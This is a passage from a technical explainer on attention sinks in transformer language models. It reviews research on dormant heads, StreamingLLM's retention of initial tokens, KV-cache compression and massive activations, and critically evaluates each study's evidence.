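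An induction head in the second layer relies on a head in the first layer that attends from each token to the one before it and copies the previous token's identity forward. In the text START A B C A, the vector at B then also records that the previous token was A. At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with these records, finds a match at B, attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next.

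To illustrate the default with made-up numbers, suppose START always gets a score of 4, a match gets 8 and everything else gets 0. Suppose also that what the head writes from START has length 0.05, and what it writes from any other token has length 1.

| Current token | Weight on START | Weight on B | Length of the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 98.2% | – | At most 0.07 |
| B | 96.5% | 1.8% | At most 0.09 |
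| C | 94.8% | 1.7% | At most 0.10 |
| Second A | 1.8% | 98.1% | About 0.98 |

The first A, B and C have no earlier copies, so the head attends mostly to START and writes very little. At the second A, the match scores 8 and START scores 4, and the head's output is about ten times as long. The softmax over these scores determines whether the head is on or off, so the head needs no separate switch.

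START's score of 4 can't come from matching, since START has no token before it. The head has to learn this default score separately, and it has to be higher than the score of a typical non-match and lower than the score of a match. A plot from Vig and Belinkov hints at such an arrangement in GPT-2. In a head that attends to earlier items in a list, some entries of the query and key vectors raise the scores of list items, while a different entry raises the score of the first token.

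Like any sink, START would need a higher score in a longer text to keep its share of the attention, and matching tokens would need a higher score still. Among 1,000 non-matching tokens that each score 0, a score of 4 would give START only 5% of the attention.

Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on random sequences of tokens repeated three times. The heads still found the earlier copies, even without grammar or meaning to guide them. The actual circuit is a little more complicated than the example, because two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The researchers found this after correcting a bug in one of their diagrams.

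They don't report how long START's value vector is or how often the heads rest on it, so the claim that an induction head does nothing there is based mostly on inspection. Still, the models have no MLPs, so they show that a head can learn a resting position without them, at least when every text starts with the same special token. MLPs may still contribute to sinks in full-sized models.

### Two heads in larger models

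Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B with an equally simple rule. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. They found that the head's shortest value vector was the one at BOS, so attending there adds little to the head's output.

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B (layer 16, head 25, counting from zero) whose behaviour depends on the type of text. It attends to various tokens in GitHub code but mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles. When they set the head's output to zero, the model's predictions became significantly worse on GitHub code but barely changed on Wikipedia text.

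Unlike the BERT studies, this experiment measures the effect of removing the same head both when it is resting and when it is active. The head's output hardly matters while it is resting. This doesn't establish that the head needs the first token in order to rest, because zeroing the output imposes a no-op regardless of where the head attends. Guo and colleagues chose this head because the condition under which it switches is easy to describe. They report that many other heads also change with context, often under conditions that are harder to interpret.

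### The Bigram-Backcopy task

To study how such heads arise, Guo and colleagues designed a small artificial task in which they knew when a head should do nothing. Each sequence starts with BOS, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. Usually, the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from a file of Shakespeare's writing. The letters "t" and "e" and the space are triggers. The character after a trigger always copies the one before it, so "he" is followed by another "h".

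They trained a transformer with one layer, one softmax head and one MLP on this task. After an ordinary character, the model needs only the current character, which the MLP can handle alone. After a trigger, it also needs the previous character, which only the head can fetch.

The trained model divided the work in just this way. From a trigger, the head attended to the previous character. From any other character, it attended to BOS, which had the shortest value vector. With the head's output set to zero, the model did worse than random guessing after triggers, but its predictions after ordinary characters didn't change. With the MLP's output set to zero, predictions after ordinary characters fell to nearly random, while those after triggers remained far better than guessing. On ordinary characters, then, this head performs a no-op in the strict sense. (Whether softmax forces a model into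 this solution is a separate question, which researchers later took up with a different trigger task.)

### How training strengthens the sink

Guo and colleagues then analysed a simplified version of the model mathematically. They start at a point in training where the MLP already predicts ordinary characters perfectly. Let $p_v$ be the correct probabilities for the character after $v$. The model's scores for the next character are then

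$$z = \log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta + \frac{1}{e^{\alpha}+M}\sum_k M_k\, \xi_k\, e_k$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention score of BOS, and $\beta$ is its value vector. The other $M$ tokens have attention scores of zero. Character $k$ occurs $M_k$ times among them and has a value vector of length $\xi_k$. The one-hot vector for character $k$ is $e_k$.

The first term alone gives the right answer, so the head can only make the prediction worse. The last term makes characters from the text more likely than they should be, and a high $\alpha$ suppresses it by drawing attention to BOS. The middle term is harmless if all entries of $\beta$ are equal, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So the value vector at BOS can be nonzero, as long as it doesn't favour any character.

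Guo and colleagues show how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reinforce each other, which they call mutual reinforcement. If the entries of $\beta$ are equal, attending to BOS does not hurt the predictions, and training keeps raising $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is high, nearly all of the head's output comes from BOS, so training removes any part of $\beta$ that changes the predictions. If $\beta$ starts as a random vector with 64 entries, this reduces its norm to about an eighth of the original.

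For a fixed $\beta$ with equal entries, they prove that $\alpha$ grows roughly as $\frac{1}{2}\log t$, where $t$ is training time. Training ten times as long adds about 1.15 to the score and cuts the attention left for other tokens to about a third of its previous value. The growth slows but never stops, which fits Bondarenko and colleagues' argument that training keeps widening the gap between scores.

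One result seems to count against the need for a sink. The model also predicts perfectly at any value of $\alpha$ if $\beta$ cancels the last term exactly:

$$\beta = c\,\mathbf{1} - e^{-\alpha}\,(M_1\xi_1, \dots, M_V\xi_V)$$

where $c$ is any constant, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $V$ is the number of characters. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the models they trained ended up with a high $\alpha$ in practice. Their own simplification probably explains the difference. The proof treats the counts $M_k$ as fixed, but real sequences contain different characters, and one value vector can't cancel all of them. A high $\alpha$ suppresses the last term whatever the sequence contains. Fesser and colleagues' single head likewise learned to use one token with a short value vector instead of relying on cancellation.

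In the original one-layer model, predictions were close to optimal after about 1,000 training steps. But the score of BOS kept rising until around step 100,000, and its value vector kept shrinking. Most of the growth in the sink's score therefore happened too late to make much difference to the predictions.

Guo and colleagues also predicted that the sink would not form without softmax. They replaced softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one. The new model learned both parts of the task within 200 steps. Its attention to BOS didn't grow, and the BOS value vector didn't shrink.

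A small model can have an attention sink without massive activations, the extremely large values that often appear in the residual stream at sink tokens. Massive activations didn't occur in models with one or two layers, although the one-layer model had a clear sink. They did appear in a three-layer model that Guo and colleagues trained with Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers. When they used plain stochastic gradient descent instead, the massive activations disappeared but the sinks remained. In another model, however, removing the first block of layers eliminated both the massive activation at BOS and the sink in the next attention layer, so the two can also depend on each other.

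Guo and colleagues examined OLMo 7B to see whether a full-sized model develops in the same way. Its developers publish checkpoints from different stages of training. OLMo has no BOS token. On the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", its heads in layer 24 came to give between 90% and 100% of their attention to the first token and the period. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the value vectors at these tokens shrank while the score of the first token rose.

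The timing fits mutual reinforcement, but something else could have driven both changes. Guo and colleagues looked at one short text and mainly one layer, and they consider the evidence for logarithmic growth in language models inconclusive. The toy task gives a convincing account of how a sink can form, and that account is plausible for OLMo, where some of the measurements support it.

### Heads that rest until called and heads that always rest

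The Llama head that works on code and the apostrophe head in Gemma rest until a particular kind of text or token appears. Other heads might rest whatever the text. The sink rate doesn't distinguish between these two types. A head that gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token from every position averages 0.9, and so does a head that gives 0.99 from nine positions in ten and 0.09 from the tenth. Removing the second head could do serious damage if it works at the tenth position.

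Ablation experiments, which remove heads and measure the effect, only partly address this. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to zero separately for each test question. They report that a model can do without the roughly 12% of its heads that are idle on a given question. The idle heads can differ between questions, so we can't infer from this figure how many heads could be deleted permanently.

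The table gives the share of heads that could be zeroed while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original, for three of the 14 models and on average.

| Model | Heads chosen by attention to the first token | Heads chosen by the best other criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The comparison somewhat favours the right-hand column, because it shows the best of 11 criteria for each model. But a single criterion, the length of a head's output relative to those of other heads in its layer, was the best in 8 of the 14 models, so luck in choosing the criterion can't explain the whole difference.

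Selecting heads by their attention to the first token worked worst in the OLMo 2 family, apparently because most heads attended to it only weakly. To select 15% of the heads in an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at an average attention of 0.077. Most heads therefore gave the first token less than 8% of their attention, and any idle heads among them must have produced their small outputs in another way. The threshold was higher, at 0.265, on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The PIQA prompts left out the five worked examples that came before each MMLU question, and average attention to the first token tends to be higher in shorter texts.

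The test also affected which layers the selected heads were in. On MMLU, the heads with the most attention to the first token were mainly in late layers, and layer 23 had the highest share, with more than 60% of its heads selected. On PIQA, they included more than half of the heads in layer 3. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected heads by relative output length instead, the share in each layer stayed about the same across three tests. Some of this inactivity may therefore persist across tests, but different heads could make up the same share each time.

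*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* comes closer to finding heads that always rest, because it removes one head at a time and keeps it off for the whole test. Removing heads with high attention to BOS had little effect on MMLU performance, especially in deeper layers. But MMLU consists mostly of questions in ordinary prose, so a head that works on code, like the one in Llama 2, could look redundant on MMLU and still matter for programming.

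*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports a different result for models that handle several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. When the researchers removed heads one at a time, heads with similarly high attention to sinks had opposite effects on performance. The researchers infer that the value vectors at the sinks carry useful information. That is possible, but the result would be the same if the heads attended to the sinks by default and affected performance only at the few tokens where they attend elsewhere. Two heads can have the same average attention to a sink and differ greatly in what they do at those tokens.

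### Retraining collapsed heads in BLOOM

Any heads that rest on every text might be wasted capacity. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, tried to recover such heads in BLOOM, a family of open language models. On a diagnostic prompt, 139 of the 384 heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter version gave the first token more than half of their attention, usually more than 80%. Schallon calls these heads collapsed and most of the others healthy.

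In all four BLOOM models that Schallon examined, the collapsed heads were mostly in the upper half of the head numbers within each layer. The paper attributes this to ALiBi, BLOOM's method of representing word order, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. In head $h$ of $H$, counting from zero, the score falls for each token of distance by

$$m_h = 2^{-8(h+1)/H}$$

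Schallon argues that the collapsed heads have the steepest penalties, but ALiBi's formula gives the opposite. With 16 heads per layer, the penalty per token is 0.71 for head 0 and 0.0039 for head 15. For a first token 100 places back, ALiBi therefore subtracts 71 from the score in head 0 and only 0.4 in head 15. The low-numbered heads can hardly attend to a distant first token, while the high-numbered heads can easily. ALiBi probably determines which heads can rest on the first token, and some "healthy" heads may be unable to reach it.

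Fifteen passes of ordinary training didn't move any of the collapsed heads away from the first token. This makes sense if the softmax is saturated, because the gradients for the attention scores are then close to zero. Schallon therefore gave the heads new random query, key and value matrices and set their output matrices to zero, so that they would add nothing at first, and then trained only these heads.

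After two rounds of this, 379 of the 384 heads counted as healthy. That label describes a head's attention pattern, and a head can attend to many tokens without contributing anything useful. Schallon measured the effect on the model's predictions by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and the results were mixed. Perplexity fell from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training text, but rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on 12 separate prompts and from 32.42 to 74.11 on a sample of web text.

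Schallon attributes the losses to specialisation in the training text. This is supported by another version of the model, trained on web text, whose perplexity on separate web text improved from 32.42 to 29.30, although it also got worse on the 12 prompts. Training the reset heads can therefore help on text of the same kind. Testing whether the gain came from freeing the heads from the first token would also require training a similar number of other parameters on the same text and comparing the perplexities.

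As a side effect of the first round, two heads in the last layer began to rest on the first token. Their own matrices hadn't changed, but their inputs had, because the retrained heads in earlier layers were now writing something different to the residual stream. Whether a head rests therefore depends on the output of earlier layers as well as on its own matrices.

In the last experiment, Schallon reset the first group of heads and 18 more, 14 of which already counted as healthy. Training perplexity fell to 12.70 before the model began to overfit, compared with 15.13 in the first round, which reset only the collapsed heads. Schallon concludes that even healthy heads in the original model were poorly arranged. But if resetting healthy heads also helps, much of the gain may come from extra training on the chosen text, and the collapsed heads may not have been wasted capacity.

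## StreamingLLM: what happens when the first tokens are dropped

Null attention made GPT-2's attention maps harder to read, but the model still worked. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues found a case where attention to the first token mattered a great deal. They wanted a chatbot to sustain a day-long conversation with a fixed amount of memory, but their models broke down once the first few tokens had left that memory. They solved this with StreamingLLM, which keeps those tokens in memory.

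### The key-value cache and the sliding window

A decoder generates text one token at a time, and for each new token every head needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The causal mask stops later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the earlier keys and values never change, and the software can store them instead of computing them again. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. *ManifoldKV* (2026) gives its size in bytes as

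$$2 \cdot L \cdot H \cdot N \cdot d_h \cdot b$$

for $L$ layers of $H$ heads, $N$ tokens, vectors with $d_h$ entries and $b$ bytes per entry. The factor of 2 covers keys and values. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads with 128 entries per vector, so at two bytes per entry each token takes up about half a megabyte. The 4,096 tokens the model was built for need about 2 gigabytes, and 4 million tokens would need about 2 terabytes. The model also has to read the whole cache at every step, as *AnchorKV* (2026) points out.

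Sliding-window attention keeps the cache at a fixed size by dropping the oldest token whenever a new one arrives after the cache is full. Xiao and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B with a window of 1,024 tokens, using the first book in PG19, a collection of long books. Over the book's 65,000 tokens, perplexity was 5,158, about as bad as guessing evenly among 5,158 tokens. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. In their plots for several models, perplexity starts to surge when the text outgrows the cache and the first token is dropped.

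Ordinary attention with a full cache doesn't solve the problem either. Its memory use keeps growing, and the models tested predicted badly on texts longer than those they were trained on. A slower method that doesn't reuse stored keys and values did work. It reruns the model on the most recent text for every new token.

This slower method works even though it also loses the opening words of the book, so the model evidently doesn't need their content. In a fresh run, the oldest remaining token is in first position and can attend only to itself, so it can become a new sink. But in a sliding window, the oldest token keeps the key and value it received in the middle of the text, when other tokens served as sinks.

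### The missing term in the softmax

Xiao and colleagues explain the breakdown by the denominator of the softmax. Let $s$ be the sink's score, $a$ its attention weight and $R$ the sum of the exponentials for all other tokens. Another token $j$ has the weight $e^{s_j}/(e^s+R)$ while the sink is in the cache and $e^{s_j}/R$ once it is gone. Since $R/(e^s+R)$ equals $1-a$, the new weight is

$$a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1-a}$$

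Dropping the sink doubles every remaining attention weight if the sink had half of the attention, and multiplies each by 100 if it had 99%. In Llama 2 7B, averaged over 256 texts, the 4,096th token often gave more than half of its attention to the first token in all but the two lowest layers.

The ratios between the remaining weights stay the same, so the head still ranks those tokens correctly. What changes is how much it writes. Let $f_s$ be the sink's value vector after the output matrix and $\bar f$ the weighted average of the other tokens' vectors. Dropping the sink changes the head's output from

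$$a f_s + (1-a)\bar f \quad \text{to} \quad \bar f$$

If $a$ is 0.98, $f_s$ has length 0.05 and $\bar f$ has length 0.5, the output has a length of at most 0.059 before the first tokens are dropped and 0.5 afterward. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds a blend of whatever is in the window. This happens in many heads at once, and each layer also receives the distorted output of the layers below.

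When the sliding window drops the first tokens, the decoder's attention to them has to go elsewhere, and this severely damages the model, as the no-op account predicts. Clark and colleagues couldn't determine from gradients what would happen in BERT if attention to [SEP] had to go elsewhere. The damage in the decoder doesn't prove the no-op account, because dropping a token removes its value vector as well as its term in the denominator, so a model that relied on a constant vector from the sink would also be damaged. Keeping $e^s$ in the denominator while setting the sink's value to zero would separate the two effects. Xiao and colleagues measured attention but not the length of value vectors, so their case for a no-op depends on the softmax argument.

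### How many tokens to keep

They also varied how many initial tokens the cache kept, holding its total size constant. The table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens of PG19, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 and 2,048 for the other models.

| Initial tokens kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT 7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
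| Pythia 12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon 7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Losing the initial tokens multiplies perplexity by 350 in Llama 2 but only by about 1.5 in Falcon. The denominator argument would explain this difference if Falcon's sinks were much weaker, but the paper doesn't compare sink strength across the four models.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that keeping one or two initial tokens usually isn't enough to restore performance, and that keeping four generally is. Their results support this only for Llama 2. In the other three models, a single token restores practically all of the lost performance.

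Xiao and colleagues suggest that models use several sinks because their training texts didn't all begin with the same token. Llama 2's developers inserted a BOS token before cutting the text into chunks, so the first token of each chunk was mostly random. This could explain Llama 2's several sinks, but Xiao and colleagues apply the explanation to all four models, and it doesn't account for why the other three need only one.

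To test whether the content of the initial tokens matters, Xiao et al. replaced the first four with line breaks in Llama 2 13B. Perplexity on the same book was 5.60, compared with 5.40 when the original tokens were kept and 5,158 when they were dropped. They infer that the position of these tokens matters more than their meaning. The difference between 5.60 and 5,158 is large enough to rule out any important role for the book's first words. However, a line break is a separator, and models often attend heavily to separators and punctuation wherever they occur, so four random nouns would have made a stricter test.

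### Training with a dedicated sink

If the lack of a consistent first token is the problem, a model that always sees the same one should need only that token. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training models with 160 million parameters from scratch. One was an ordinary model, and another had an extra learned token, the sink token, at the start of every training sample. A third used a variant of softmax that Evan Miller had proposed in 2023:

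$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

The added 1 lets the weights on real tokens sum to less than one. It has the same effect as an extra token whose key and value are both zero, so they call this model "Zero Sink". They also trained a model with two sink tokens. The table shows perplexity on one PG19 book, with a cache of 1,024 tokens.

| Initial tokens kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
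| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| One learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| Two learned sink tokens | 1,262 | 25.73 | 18.05 | 18.05 |

The model trained with one learned sink token needs no other tokens from the start of the text. It depends on that token far more than the ordinary model depends on its first token, as the first column shows. The model trained with two sink tokens needs both, so a consistent beginning doesn't by itself produce a single sink. Models seem to learn to use whichever tokens always appear at the start.

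The zero sink helped less. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether it counts among the tokens kept, but it probably does, as the learned tokens do. In that case, perplexity is 29,214 without the 1 in the denominator, and 19.90 with the 1 but no real initial token. Adding one real token lowers perplexity to 18.27, so this model had learned to use its opening tokens as a second sink even though it already had a way to attend to nothing.

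One possible reason is that the zero sink's score is fixed at zero. With 1,024 tokens in the cache, a head has to push all their scores down to about −11.5 to put 99% of its attention on the sink. With a real token as the sink, the model can instead learn a key that gives that token a high score, which may be easier.

The sink token did no visible harm. Training loss followed nearly the same curve with and without it, and results on seven standard tests were similar. These are small models, apparently trained once each, so differences of a few hundredths in perplexity are not meaningful. Still, Xiao and colleagues recommended a sink token for all future models, and some later developers built in a learned sink.

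### Four million tokens

Keeping the first tokens isn't enough, because the distance between them and the current token keeps growing. StreamingLLM therefore counts positions within the cache, not within the text. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, and the model is decoding token 9, the method assigns these eight tokens positions 0 to 7.

The size of this correction is easiest to see in MPT, which uses ALiBi, the distance penalty also used in BLOOM. Even in the head with the mildest penalty, ALiBi subtracts 1/256 from a score for each token of distance. After 4 million tokens, it would subtract about 15,600 from the first token's score, so that token could no longer act as a sink. When distance is measured within a cache of 1,024 tokens, it subtracts about 4.

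Llama 2, Falcon and Pythia use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. For these models, StreamingLLM stores the keys before rotation and rotates them at every step according to their current position in the cache. The method suits any decoder whose attention scores depend on relative distance.

Xiao and colleagues ran StreamingLLM on more than 4 million tokens from PG19, using ten models from the four families, with between 2.8 and 70 billion parameters. Perplexity stayed stable without any retraining. StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as the method that recomputes the window. The speed comes from reusing the cache. A plain sliding window would be about as fast, but its output would not be usable without the four extra tokens that StreamingLLM keeps.

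They also fed Llama 2 chat models a continuous stream of multiple-choice science exam questions. The 70-billion-parameter model answered 91.4% of the easier set correctly with StreamingLLM and 91.3% when it saw each question separately. With a plain sliding window, it scored 0.1%, far below chance, because it produced random text instead of one of the answers.

### Text that has left the cache

StreamingLLM lets a model keep running, but the model can't use text it has dropped. In another test, Xiao and colleagues fed a stream of short lines to a version of Llama 2 7B with an extended context and regularly asked it about information from a fixed distance back.

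| Distance back to the answer | Accuracy, 2,048-token cache | Accuracy, 16,384-token cache |
|---|---|---|
| 460 tokens | 85.8% | 77.7% |
| 1,840 tokens | 75.3% | 73.8% |
| 2,300 tokens | 0% | 40.5% |
| 13,800 tokens | 0% | 28.5% |
| 18,400 tokens | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy drops to zero once the answer is no longer in the cache. The model computed the retained tokens' upper-layer keys and values while earlier text was still available, so they can carry some information about dropped tokens, but evidently not enough to answer the questions. The larger cache covers more of the earlier text but lowers accuracy on questions about recent lines, so the model also has trouble using everything it keeps.

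StreamingLLM also does worse on tasks that need the text it drops. On NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, Llama 2 7B scored 18.7 when it saw the first and last 1,750 tokens, but 11.6 when StreamingLLM kept four initial tokens and the latest 3,496. Keeping 1,750 initial tokens in StreamingLLM raised the score to 18.2. Four initial tokens are enough to stabilise the softmax, but Xiao and colleagues suspect that keeping only four lost important information from the opening of the prompt.

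### Sink tokens in current cache compression

The 2023 experiments used models trained on a few thousand tokens. Context windows now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so exceeding the training length is a much rarer problem, but the cache still takes up a lot of memory. Researchers have kept StreamingLLM's sink tokens and concentrated on its main weakness, the loss of everything between them and the recent window. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) notes that the method discards this text based only on its position, but *SelKV* (2026) observes that this avoids having to calculate each token's importance.

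A common approach is to add selected older tokens to the two groups that StreamingLLM keeps. In each set of stored keys and values, *KVpop* (2026) keeps a few sink tokens, a window of recent tokens and a limited number of older tokens that a small trained module ranks highest. The module rates a token only after processing some of the text that follows it. *NestedKV* (2026) also keeps sink tokens permanently and tests how its results depend on their number.

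*Make Each Token Count* (2026) estimates how long each token will stay useful. The researchers expect sinks and separators to lose their usefulness more slowly than tokens that matter only for the current passage. A cache that used such a score could keep the sinks without a special rule for the first positions. *SPHERICAL KV* (2026) reviews the field and describes a general shift from fixed rules to learned decisions about what to store.

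Some measures of importance don't protect the sinks. *SelKV* describes an earlier method, VATP, that multiplies a token's attention weight by the size of its value vector, much like Kobayashi and colleagues' value-weighted attention. A sink with a very short value vector would therefore rank low. Evicting it would directly remove very little from the head's output but would greatly increase the weights on all the other tokens, so a method that relies on this measure should protect the sinks separately.

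Eviction is also usually final, even if a dropped token becomes relevant later. *QEvict* (2026) instead stores less important stretches of text at lower precision. They still take part in attention, and the method can promote them again if they become important. *AnchorKV* retains an approximate version of every token. It reports higher scores at 20-fold compression than every eviction method it tested at 10-fold compression, across three model sizes and three sets of long-text tasks. Since no token disappears completely, the sink's term stays in the denominator, as long as the approximation preserves its score.

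### Names and credits

Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" four years after Vig and Belinkov used "null attention" and Clark and colleagues used "no-op". Elhage and colleagues had also written of a resting position in 2021.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* cites none of these earlier papers. The Clark in its reference list is Peter Clark, whose team compiled the exam questions, not Kevin Clark, who studied BERT. The omission is notable because Xiao and colleagues show the sink on [SEP] in BERT and present it as an extension of their own finding.

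Xiao and colleagues do cite Bondarenko and colleagues, who had studied a no-op head in BERT, for a similar observation. The 2023 result can fairly be called a rediscovery that started from a different problem and was indirectly linked to the earlier BERT work. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge concurrent work by Han and colleagues, who had arrived at a similar combination of adjusted distances and a Λ-shaped attention pattern while studying why models fail on long texts.

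The circuits research had a closer connection to BERT. Elhage and colleagues write that Kobayashi and colleagues had "also recently introduced" value-weighted attention. The "also" suggests that Elhage's group may have thought of it separately, but they credit Kobayashi's group and say that earlier studies of attention heads helped their work.

In 2025, Barbero and colleagues credited Xiao and colleagues with the term "attention sink" and listed "null attention" and "no-op" as earlier terms. They traced "no-op" to two 2019 papers on BERT, one by Clark and colleagues and one by Brunner and colleagues. They thank Yonatan Belinkov, a co-author of the GPT-2 study, for suggesting additional references, which may be why they included the older terms.

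Several groups found the pattern in different models and for different reasons, so it clearly isn't peculiar to one model or one way of plotting attention. Their agreement on the explanation is weaker evidence that the explanation is right. Clark, Vig, Xiao and their colleagues all started from attention weights and reasoned that a head with nothing to do must still attend somewhere, so they mostly made the same argument rather than testing it separately. The measurements of value vectors are more independent evidence.

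Papers still don't always connect the two bodies of research. *QEvict* cites StreamingLLM for attention sinks, but cites Clark and colleagues for the finding that attention captures syntax and links between words that refer to the same thing.

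## How a decoder turns its first position into a sink

A decoder needs a token at the start of a text that most heads can find and that adds little to their output. The architecture doesn't provide one, so the model has to learn during training to turn whatever token comes first into one. Xiao and colleagues' line-break experiment suggests that the decoder hardly needs the opening words themselves.

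The early layers detect the first token, and an MLP writes a few extremely large values into its residual stream. When later layers normalise this vector, those values dominate it and little of the token's own content remains, so the token has nearly the same key in every text. Later heads learn queries that match this key, and value matrices that map the same vector to a value vector with a small norm. Each step has good evidence in at least one model, but the details differ between models, and a sink may not require all of the steps.

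### Massive activations

The large values get their name from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which calls a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer's output. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value listed is 2,622, against a median of 0.2, and at most four of the roughly 40,000 values a layer outputs for a short sentence meet the definition. The massive values always occur in the same two dimensions, on the first token and on the first period or line break. They appear suddenly in the output of the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

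In GPT-2, MPT and Llama 2 13B, massive activations occur only on the first token, whatever it is. In Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, they also occur on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of", possibly because these tokens carry little meaning that could be lost. The line-break experiment also used Llama 2 13B, so the line breaks probably worked because they came first, not because they were separators.

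From the third layer of Llama 2 7B onwards, attention goes mostly to the tokens that have massive activations. The attention scores for these tokens are slightly positive, while the average scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative.

Sun, Chen and colleagues then changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

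| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B perplexity | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 13B perplexity | Llama 2 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. The model therefore needs the massive activations, but they don't have to vary with the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to bias terms, the constants that a network layer adds to its output regardless of the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) similarly describes other tokens as receiving nearly the same contribution from these positions, which would make attention to them a no-op of the constant kind.

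Setting the massive activations to zero removes two of their effects at once, so the collapse in the second row doesn't show which one the model depends on. The change makes the token harder for heads to find, and it also uncovers the token's own content, which the large values had been hiding, so heads that still attended to the token would receive that content.

### Recognising the first token

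Under the causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, while every later token can average several value vectors. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* argues that Llama models use this difference to identify the first token, and calls the layers that do so the P0-Sink Circuit (P0 for position zero).

The argument rests on a simple model of averaging. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and share a common direction, with cosine similarity $\alpha$ to it, and are otherwise random. If a token divides its attention into weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of the head's output $c$ is

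$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first token attends only to itself, with a weight of 1, so its output keeps its full length. At later tokens, averaging cancels part of the random component. If $\alpha^2$ is 0.5 and attention is even, the typical length falls to 0.87 at the second token and 0.71 at the 64th. The first token's output also varies less in direction from text to text, because no other tokens are mixed into it.

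The measured lengths in the first layer, on text without BOS, follow this pattern.

| Tokens before the current one | 0 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The first token's vector differs clearly in length from the 65th's, but in the smaller model it differs from the second's by only 1%. Length alone looks like a poor way to tell the first two tokens apart, so the consistent direction probably matters more.

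Interventions support the general idea better than these averages do. In experiments the paper cites, Li and colleagues (2026) blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, and that token became a sink. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output had the same effect, but lengthening its vector in the residual stream did not.

Repeated tokens provide another test. Llama and Mistral models use RoPE, which adds no position information to the value vectors. If a text repeats a single token, every first-layer head in these models averages identical value vectors and so produces the same output at every position. The first token then can't be distinguished from the others, and Gu and colleagues had found that the sink disappears in this case.

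### From a large value to a fixed key

An MLP then has to turn a modest difference into an enormous one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how this happens in Llama 2 7B. The MLPs in Llama models multiply two projections of their input, entry by entry. In the layer that creates the massive activations, the relevant rows of the two projection matrices point in almost the same direction, so the product is close to a square. For each affected dimension $k$, the MLP writes about

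$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised input, $\lambda_k$ is a large constant and $s$ is a direction that all the affected dimensions share. An input with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to $s$ produces 81 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.1. The shared direction also explains why the same few dimensions always rise together and in nearly fixed proportions.

Later layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these dimensions, so the massive activations persist in the residual stream. Near the end of the network, one or more layers cancel them by adding equally large values with the opposite sign.

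Before each attention layer and each MLP, Llama models rescale the token's vector $h$, which has $d$ entries, to a standard length:

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

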